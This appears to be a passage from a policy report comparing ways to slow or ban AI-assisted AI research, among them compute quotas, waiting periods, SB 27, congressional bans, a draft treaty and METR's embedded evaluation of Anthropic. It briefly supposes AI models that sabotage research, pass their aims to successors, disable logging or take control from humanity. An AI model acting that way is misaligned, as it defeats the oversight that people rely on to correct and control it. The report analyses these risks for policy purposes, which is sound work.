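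In November, two members of the group proposed a single maximum instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would cap capability research at, for example, 15 percent of compute. In their example of a company with no cap, capability research uses 64 percent of compute and serving customers uses 19 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

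A cap of this kind weakens as the company grows. Cutting the research teams' share of compute from 64 percent to 15 leaves them with less than a quarter of what they had. But on the trends that Genewein and colleagues described, a company's total compute grows about 3.75-fold each year, so the teams would be back to their old amount after about 13 months. With a 5 percent share, it would take about 23 months. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests an absolute limit as one option, such as an amount equal to 10 percent of compute spending at the end of 2026. That limit would not grow with the company, although better algorithms would still let the teams do more with the same compute.

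Companies could also disguise research as work for customers. A developer could pay an outside firm to produce training data with the developer's own model, count this as serving a customer, and then bring the data back. It could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how much of their work for customers feeds into training.

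Regulators enforcing the quota for safety research would struggle to tell safety work from capability work. The AI Futures Project would avoid having to make that distinction by requiring companies to publish the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments to protect it, which would make the experiments less relevant to real models. The group would start with a quota of about 5 percent, permit some redactions, and raise the quota once the arrangement worked.

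The published research would probably still improve capabilities somewhat. The group's own forecast assumes that it would help as much as another 5 percent of compute, doubling the effective share from 5 percent to 10. Larsen and Dean are stricter and count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Companies would find this rule harder to exploit, but they would have less reason to do safety research with practical uses, since it would count against the 15 percent.

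A constant quota also provides most of its extra time early, while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help more with safety research.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the second delays new capabilities, which gives safety work more time. In his model, if full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

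This suggests that much of a quota's benefit could come from more safety research rather than from slowing anything down. However, Gan assumed the 75 percent figure, and his regulator cannot delay any capability past a deadline, which probably limits how much slowing down could achieve.

### Limits on the age of research models

A model-age limit restricts which AI models a company may use for AI research without restricting its chips. Under the AI Futures Project's version, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, the newest model can complete tasks about four times as long as those a model nine months older can complete, so the research agents would be noticeably weaker than the best available.

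Besides slowing progress, the delay postpones the day when a model can sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them in research, which is the opposite of what they do now. Outsiders would then have time to find a model's flaws before it helped to build anything.

A freeze would instead bar models above a fixed capability level from AI research, whatever their age. Age limits and freezes both slow AI progress less than a compute cap at first, but more once AI systems do most of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would therefore combine a compute cap with an age limit or freeze if that were politically feasible.

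Auditors would have to decide from a model's activity whether it was doing AI research. If the limit applied only inside the company that made the model, a start-up could use the model for AI research months before that company could. Applying the same limit to customers would prevent this, but the company would then have to monitor what its customers do and refuse some of them.

### Amodei's waiting period

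A waiting period is a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to improve future models. It works like an age limit but is usually shorter. Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law that includes a waiting period as its speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The law's other four elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and capability thresholds that would block models whose safety had not kept up.

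Amodei sees AI self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing data-filtering code. At the other, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. To draw a line between the two, a law would bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

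When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic's own trial delays its use by 14 days, but only for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security work may use the new model immediately, and that Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

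The wording has gaps that a statute would need to close. Ten successive updates that each improve a model by 5 percent compound to a 63 percent improvement, yet perhaps no version is "significantly" more capable than the one before. A law could measure the total gain since the last model that completed a waiting period. The trial also covers only the days after training, but unfinished versions of a model may already be useful for research during a long training run. A rule should bar that use as well.

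### How much time a wait buys

A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days if the company can keep using the old model in the meantime. Suppose a new generation takes 180 days of work without help from AI. The old model makes this work go 1.5 times as fast, and the new one makes it go twice as fast. With no wait, the company uses the new model throughout and finishes in 90 days. With the wait, it uses the old model for the first 14 days and then switches to the new one, finishing in 93.5 days.

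During a 14-day wait, the company does 21 days' worth of work with the old model. The remaining 159 days' worth takes 79.5 days with the new model, for a total of 93.5 days. The second column shows a much faster loop, in which the old model triples the pace of work and the new one makes it ten times as fast.

| Wait | Old model 1.5 times, new model 2 times | Old model 3 times, new model 10 times |
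|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 93.5 days | 27.8 days |
| 90 days | 112.5 days | 60 days |

As long as the wait ends before the work does, the delay is

*W* × (1 − *o*/*n*),

where *W* is the length of the wait, *o* is the speed with the old model and *n* is the speed with the new one. Each day of waiting costs a quarter of a day in the slow loop and 0.7 of a day in the fast one, because the company gives up a much better tool. The delay is also larger compared with the shorter cycle. A 14-day wait makes the slow cycle 4 percent longer and the fast cycle 54 percent longer.

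In the fast loop, a 90-day wait more than triples the time needed to build the next generation. Using only the old model, the company finishes it in 60 days, before it may use the new model for research. The AI Futures Project thinks such a rule could win over people who doubt that AI research will accelerate sharply, because if they are right, the rule would be only a small burden.

The example leaves out several factors. A training run may take weeks whichever model helped to prepare it, chip shortages can hold up any model's experiments, and companies work on several generations at once. Most importantly, it covers only one generation. A delayed model starts helping with its successor later, so delays accumulate from one generation to the next.

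Two simulations include this effect, both based on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes that a wait of 60 to 90 days starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. This wait delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks.

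*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", but on these figures the delay is well short of the year or two he hoped for. Because both estimates depend on the same forecasting model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

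Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. In Lifland's simulation, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments in the meantime and will use what they learn in the training run.

### Stored work and exemptions

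A company can lose less time to a wait by reordering its work. In the slow loop, suppose the old model makes half of the work go twice as fast and the other half only 1.2 times as fast, which still averages 1.5. If the team starts with the half that the old model speeds up most, a 14-day wait causes no delay, because the new model would not have done that work any faster. A 90-day wait delays the work by 18 days instead of 22.5.

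Staff could also use the wait to write plans, prepare data and queue experiments for the new model to start on the day the wait ends. A longer wait gives them more time to prepare, but they eventually run out of useful preparation to do. Short waits are easier to fit into a company's existing schedule. A 14-day rule, for example, would not delay a company that would have spent two weeks testing a new model before giving it to researchers anyway.

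Unused capacity is a larger worry when limits on compute last a long time. The AI Futures Project warns that chips kept out of capability research under an international agreement could produce a very fast surge in AI capabilities if the agreement collapsed. Officials could reduce this danger by raising a cap in steps instead of lifting it all at once.

Exemptions can undo a limit even when a company follows it honestly. If a new model is allowed to do safety work during the waiting period, it might build an automatic grader that the training team then uses on the next model. Security work is also hard to separate from work that speeds up AI development, since an agent that repairs faults in a company's training systems may also make them run faster.

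The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from an age limit, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complex or too easy to exploit. Dropping them would be a serious loss, because the newest model may be the best tool for checking other models of its generation. A better rule would permit the exempt work but, except for urgent security repairs, bar the company from using the results in future models until the wait ends. The company would also have to log what the new model produced.

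### Ceilings on risk and danger thresholds

Quotas and waiting periods slow safe and dangerous research alike. In August the AI Futures Project described a cap on risk as the ideal limit, because it restricts the danger directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as AI systems permanently taking control from humanity. The company would have to keep this chance below a set maximum, for example 1 percent a month.

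A company could then choose how to reduce the risk. It might switch to a safer but less efficient design, or withdraw a model that staff had caught trying to pass its own aims to its successor. A general slowdown would not reward either step. A company with strong evidence of safety could also move faster.

A 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month is very high. If three companies each took this risk, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach about 40 percent after 17 months. The AI Futures Project chose the 1 percent figure by assuming, for illustration, that full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover and that the US acting alone could reduce this to around 40 percent while staying ahead of China. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

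Assessors can't check such estimates against a record of past catastrophes. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 percent, the average is above the 1 percent threshold and the company must slow down, even though the middle estimate is well below that threshold. The AI Futures Project would use a weighted average, so the choice of assessors and their weights could decide the result. Companies would press for lenient assessors, and a government could choose assessors or weights to punish a company it disliked.

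By November the group's blog had published an argument that it was too early to rely on this method. Westover writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Because standards are unclear and commercial pressure is strong, he expects dangerous models to receive "a stamp of approval". He adds that blocking only dangerous uses of models does not address the theft of research methods, which rivals could use even if the company itself was careful. He would first impose a simple rule, such as a six-month age limit or a cap on research compute, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

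Amodei's fifth principle, which would block models whose capabilities had got ahead of their safety, would depend on much the same judgements. Lifland prefers caps on research compute for that reason, but still thinks the government should be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

The incentives that Fist and colleagues suggest would start only once automated research crossed a danger threshold, and would favour wider use of existing models as well as safety research. This approach has little downside if the threshold is never reached, and it keeps useful AI available. But incentives may be too weak for a company that expects an enormous reward from getting ahead, and the scheme depends on noticing in time that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic may have taken nearly four months to announce that it had met its own threshold, which is long enough for a company in the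 fast loop with no wait to complete six generations.

### Who should set the pace

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is almost worthless. If six more generations of Claude lead to a model that Anthropic can no longer stop, he calculates that waiting 14 days for each would delay that model by only 84 days. He compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver should stop.

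His figure of 84 days is generous, as he says, because it assumes that nobody makes progress during a wait. By the formula in the example, six waits would add 21 days in the slow loop and about 59 in the fast one. Lifland sees more value in the trial as practice with a method that a law could later extend. That seems the better argument for it, because 14 days is long enough to find out whether staff follow the rule and whether evaluators can check this, even if the wait barely slows anything.

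Häggström also objects that Amodei wants a longer wait for everyone but will not adopt it alone. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

The usual reply is that a company that waits alone may lose its lead. In the slow loop, a 90-day wait adds 22.5 days to each generation, or 90 days over four generations. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could fall behind within a few generations. If a less careful company took its place, the danger might be no smaller. This is an argument for a law that binds every leading developer at once. It is a weaker excuse for not waiting when a company believes its next model could cause a catastrophe, because being overtaken would not make that model safer.

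The same objection about China applies to a national law. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's roughly ninefold advantage in AI compute matters more than a lead of a few months.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to companies setting the pace at all. He accepts that Amodei is genuinely concerned but argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that monitoring does not work without the threat of heavy fines.

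Anthropic's record gives this some support, since the company had already replaced its pledge to stop training a model it could not be sure was safe. The 14-day trial is just as easy to withdraw. However, Karpf wrote before the November essay, which proposes binding law and a government power to block even the internal use of a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law, and that obeying such a law should not protect a company from liability for harm.

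These concessions partly answer the charge of self-interest, but a waiting period would still suit a market leader, which would keep its lead if every company slowed down by about the same amount. A legislature can adopt Amodei's idea without letting his company choose the length of the wait, the exemptions or who enforces it.

### A bill that combines two limits

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California on 7 December 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. From 1 April 2027, the bill would limit the share of compute that the largest developers may spend on frontier AI research and impose a waiting period on their new models. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. From July 2027, a state agency could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of safety research.

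The waiting period would start from the last change to a model's weights, so that a company could not avoid it through a series of small updates. This could also discourage minor safety fixes, since each one would restart the waiting period.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they find several ways around it. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company could therefore do its research with new models below that threshold, which can probably already outperform the older, larger models that would be permitted after a wait of several months. They would remove or revise this exemption. Start-ups could also use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any wait, and the results might reach the developer.

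They estimate that the bill could gain about a year, which they call quite optimistic. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he endorses it now because he thinks the danger is close. Congress could override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in the House would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

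## Prohibiting or pausing AI-assisted development

A ban would stop at least some use of AI to build AI, either permanently or until certain conditions are met, whereas speed limits let companies continue with older models or fewer chips. Three members of the US Congress have proposed bans, and researchers have drafted an international agreement that would go much further. None of these proposals was in force in early December 2026.

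| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who decides | Penalties | What would end it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence; systems with a precursor trait; advanced AI development during a pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | The pause ends once the department has safety rules and a review process; the ban on superintelligence is permanent | Introduced in September 2026 |
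| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | A new licensing agency | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system | Federal safeguards and the agency's approval | Planned as of 29 September 2026 |
| Casar's shorter bill | Recursive self-improvement | Not specified | Not specified | "Better control on the situation" | An idea for the next Congress |
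| Draft international agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | A council led by the US and China | Sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project | A way to develop superintelligence safely, possibly decades away | A research proposal |

### The proposals in Congress

Sanders and Casar's bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers superintelligence and systems with any precursor trait, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason notes that it also applies to models that a company deploys only internally. The pause covers advanced AI development more generally. After the pause, according to Roll Call, developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

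The two parts fit together badly. After the pause, a developer could submit a plan for a new model, but a model that was good at AI research would still have a forbidden trait. Unless the department could grant exceptions, the pause would in effect never end for the leading companies.

Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The "corporate death penalty" usually means dissolving a company. Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Since the bill forbids traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, an engineer might be guilty just for continuing to train a model they suspect would be good at AI research.

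Some people in the AI industry support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse on 3 January unless it passes before then. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal between the US and China, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, saying it preferred "a more measured approach".

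Khanna's bill is closer to a licensing scheme. Stan reports that it would create a new federal agency to license the training and deployment of models. The agency could approve self-improvement once federal safeguards existed. Independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report directly to the agency, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing models.

Its offences would be easier to prove than those in the Sanders–Casar bill. Employees would commit a crime by disabling safeguards such as a kill switch, logging or a containment system, and these actions usually leave traces. The law would need an exception for repairs, because an engineer may have to turn off a faulty logging tool during an outage. It would also need to cover cases in which an AI agent disables the logging, since employees might not know about it.

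Casar's shorter bill is only an idea so far. In November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. It would probably need a lot of that support, because President Trump, who said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", might veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

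### The draft international agreement

A national ban leaves developers in other countries free to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition that nearly every state would eventually join.

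The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller training runs would need neither. The upper threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the compute the draft would allow, so the agreement would forbid new models trained with that much. The US and China would initially run the executive council and could change the thresholds as technology advanced.

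Scher and colleagues do not think a compute cap would be enough, because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, within two years a training run at the cap would produce a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If a research ban slowed that growth to 1.5-fold a year, reaching the same point would take more than eleven years.

The draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second category could include better ways to train one model across many small sites. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a single 2017 paper made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. If another breakthrough made it possible to train powerful AI on consumer hardware, governments would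 need much more intrusive controls, and those controls would fail sooner.

To check compliance with the compute cap, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. They could use company reports, electricity data, inspections and intelligence work to find hidden chips. Such monitoring is feasible because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips from a small number of suppliers. But the upper threshold is low enough that inspectors would also have to look for much smaller clusters. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

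Banned research would be harder to find. A hundred such chips could complete a training run of 10²² operations in about three days, so a team could test many new algorithms without needing approval. The draft relies largely on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover this work.

The agreement would let people keep using existing models, and this has become a larger problem since November 2025. Chip monitoring would begin by checking whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. This check would miss a research agent that designs a better training method, because the agent is an existing model running normally. Inspectors would also need to know what the model was working on. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would work if governments adopted it at the time, but warned that later advances could weaken it.

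### Reasons for a ban

Scher and colleagues accept that a ban is usually not the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of this would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about an unprecedented event, but governments regulate nuclear power and other industries because of far smaller risks.

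A ban can also avoid some disputes over measurement. METR and Anthropic had access to the same private data and still could not say for certain whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. To enforce a ban on agents choosing their own experiments, officials would only need evidence that agents had made those choices, whatever the pace of progress.

A ban does not always make clear what is prohibited. The Sanders–Casar bill forbids systems that can "greatly accelerate" AI research, so someone would have to measure the acceleration. A ban on unsupervised research would lead to arguments over what counts as supervision. A cap on training compute is the clearest rule, but it would not cover an agent that improves algorithms without training a large model.

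A stronger argument is that a self-improvement loop could be hard to stop once running. In the earlier example of a fast loop, a company produced a new generation of models every 18 days. If officials took 90 days to investigate and get a court order, the company could produce five generations in the meantime. A ban already in force could prevent the loop from starting, but only if companies obeyed it or officials caught violations early.

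Emergency powers are an alternative to a ban or pause. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their most advanced models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to act against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. This would not restrict ordinary AI development, but it would work only if officials noticed the danger in time. Turning off a data centre doesn't erase what AI-assisted development has already produced, since staff would remember the methods and someone might have copied the model's weights.

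Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system capable of improving itself would have reason to fear more capable systems. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume and that regulators should focus more on other dangers. His argument applies to a system acting on its own, but companies tell their research agents to build better models. An agent that feared its successor might sabotage the work instead of refusing it, which would be a reason for closer supervision.

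### When a ban should end

The Sanders–Casar pause would end when the new department was running and had set its rules. Anyone could check whether this had happened, but meeting these conditions would not mean AI had become safer. The pause could last indefinitely if Congress never funded the department.

A five-year moratorium, the idea behind a bill reported in June 2026, would instead give companies a definite end date to plan around, but they could stockpile chips in the meantime. If a company's computing power doubled every year, it would have 32 times as much by the end, and AI capabilities could then rise very quickly. A law could limit the stockpiles or lift the moratorium in steps.

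Other supporters would keep a ban until there was evidence of safety. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, included in *Superintelligence ban* on Kris Yotam's wiki, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Lawmakers would have to decide whose agreement counted as a consensus and how to measure public support. Proof of safety would be even harder to obtain, and a ban that required it might never end, since according to Westover nobody yet knows how to provide it.

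A legislature could combine these approaches, for example by passing a ban that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it after reading a public report from independent experts. This would make elected politicians take responsibility for continuing the ban, though it would not settle the scientific question.

### Problems that better drafting could fix

Reason objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw today's AI. This is mostly a drafting problem, because the bill bans AI systems that have a certain ability instead of banning an activity. A narrower ban could apply only to companies that let AI systems choose or design experiments for a frontier model without meaningful human review, and only above a minimum amount of compute.

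The same law could fine careless companies and reserve prison terms for people who knowingly broke the ban. Engineers could ask the agency whether a planned project was legal and rely on its written answer. With these changes, ordinary code completion and most current uses of leading models would remain legal.

Such a law would be much closer to a human review requirement with criminal penalties than to a ban on AI-assisted development. Companies could keep using agents as long as qualified people examined their plans. This would address the loss of oversight, but it would slow progress only by the time the reviews took. To stop recursive self-improvement entirely, lawmakers would have to forbid some work that people had reviewed and understood, and they would again have to distinguish ordinary engineering from the start of a self-improvement loop.

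Governments can ban something before it exists. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* nevertheless objects that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist." The objection is stronger against a vague definition, because lawmakers have no real example of superintelligence on which to test one. It is much weaker against a ban on letting agents run AI research unsupervised, since agents already do research.

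Better drafting could also stop American companies from moving banned work to a foreign subsidiary. The law could cover projects they fund or control anywhere in the world and computing power they rent abroad. The Sanders–Casar bill already forbids funding a banned system. But no American law can bind a Chinese company that does all its work in China.

### Objections to the idea itself

Foreign competition is therefore a problem for any national ban, even a well-written one. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the American pause would take effect with or without one. If Scher and colleagues are right that the lead is six months, a longer pause could leave a foreign company at the frontier. If the lead is a year, as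 the AI Futures Project estimates, Congress would have more time, but not enough for a ban that might last decades.

Supporters of a global ban reply that other countries would have no reason to cheat. Another page on the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, concedes that a reckless government might take a 5 percent chance of killing everyone for a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power. It argues that the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would want to avoid their own deaths. But leaders would have to accept the argument first, and Trump's remark about winning suggests he does not. An agreement also has to work when some governments doubt the danger or suspect each other of cheating. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the coalition check compliance and, if necessary, disrupt a secret project.

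A serious objection to the international draft is that it limits research. A rule against running agents on a frontier model regulates conduct and can leave scientists free to publish. But if people can keep publishing better algorithms, the compute cap becomes less effective every year. The research ban is mainly meant to prevent this, though the book's website acknowledges that no law can stop AI scientists from thinking.

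Governments have struggled to keep technical ideas secret before. In 1979, a US court temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that year after a newspaper printed similar information. AI algorithms would be harder to contain because far more people work on them and can test many of them with few chips. Narrower wording could leave most of computer science unrestricted, but governments would still have to suppress some useful ideas for the cap to last. Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think AI development on its current course creates more.

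Any real ban or pause would also delay better models for medicine, science and ordinary work, and some people might die waiting for treatments that those models would have helped to find. The loss would be smaller if people could keep using existing models. If organisations adapt slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, today's models will probably continue to bring new benefits for years. The draft agreement relies on this too, since it would preserve current AI applications.

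Safety researchers would also lose some of their best tools. If today's models are better for studying alignment than those of 2023, as Amodei argues, future ones might be better still. A long ban would give researchers more time but keep them working with older models. The Sanders–Casar bill makes this worse because it forbids possessing a system with a precursor trait, which could stop an independent laboratory from studying a dangerous model. A licence for isolated safety research would solve that problem, but researchers still couldn't test their methods on stronger models that the ban had prevented anyone from building.

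## Verifying compliance at home and across borders

A company could break any of the rules described so far without outsiders noticing, because most of the evidence is in its own logs, code and data centres. Within one country, inspectors can demand these records and courts can punish a company that falsifies them. Fist and colleagues think domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology. Rival countries can't rely on each other's courts, so an agreement between them would need measurements that both sides trust.

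### What an inspector must be able to see

| Rule | What the inspector must see | What a breach looks like in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The internal documents behind each public statement or report | Internal estimates that contradict published ones; incidents in the logs that the company never reported |
| Waiting period | Every use of the new model, with the user and purpose; the code and data that go into later models | The new model's output in a later model's code or data before the wait ends |
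| Compute quota | All the company's chips and the purpose of each job they run | "Customer" work with no real customer; capability experiments charged to the safety budget |
| Ban | Training runs, the activity of research agents, and chips at undeclared sites | A large training run under another name; agents that choose experiments without a reviewer |

A disclosure can mislead without being false. Anthropic's public risk report in August put its speed-up below two, and according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An inspector who had only the public version could not have known that the private one was less certain. A law that forbids only false statements might not cover this case, so a disclosure rule should also forbid misleading omissions.

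To enforce a compute quota, auditors have to confirm that work reported as being for outside customers really is, and that none of its output is used as training data. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but would still prefer auditors inside the company. A complete pause is simpler to check, because any training run is a breach if companies may use their chips only to serve customers. A company could still generate training data before the pause and save it for later.

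### From public documents to data-centre traffic

At a minimum, an inspector can read what companies publish, such as risk frameworks and system cards. These documents show what a company has promised and sometimes reveal a contradiction, but they seldom show whether staff kept the promises.

With more access, the inspector can question the company. METR (2026) worked largely this way when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR could also run its own tests on the model for ten business days. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. When METR reviewed an earlier risk report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared five passages that the public version left out (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated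 R&D" section*). This method is limited by what the evaluator knows to ask and what the company chooses to show.

Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could leave the process silently at any time, according to a footnote cited in a reader's comment on the report. The public would then be unable to tell whether a company had withdrawn after bad results or never taken part.

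An evaluator with an employee-like account can search the company's code, documents and logs without asking for each item. An embedded evaluator has this access continuously and also works alongside staff, which makes it easier to hear about plans early and to notice concerns that nobody has written down.

Direct measurement depends less on the company's honesty. A network tap, for example, monitors the traffic on a data centre's cables. Customers' requests and the answers to them travel in and out of the data centre, while much of the traffic from research agents stays inside, so a tap could help check a quota on outside work. A carelessly designed tap could expose customers' private data. A tap would be less useful for checking a waiting period, because the amount of traffic does not show what a model is working on.

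### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

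Six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive details.

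For its November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR received data that included training compute in each area, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR list quoted by Mowshowitz. An inspector checking a compute quota would need much of the same information. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

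METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made heavy redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

In September, before Anthropic announced these terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

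The staffing objection looks strong. In the November study, a small team spent eleven weeks on one main question about one company. Six people could not also check every use of every new model unless they relied heavily on automated tools.

METR lacks the powers of the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison. Examiners from the US agency that supervises national banks can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agency can order changes, and it funds itself through mandatory fees on banks. METR can publish its findings, though, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Legal powers also don't guarantee effective supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

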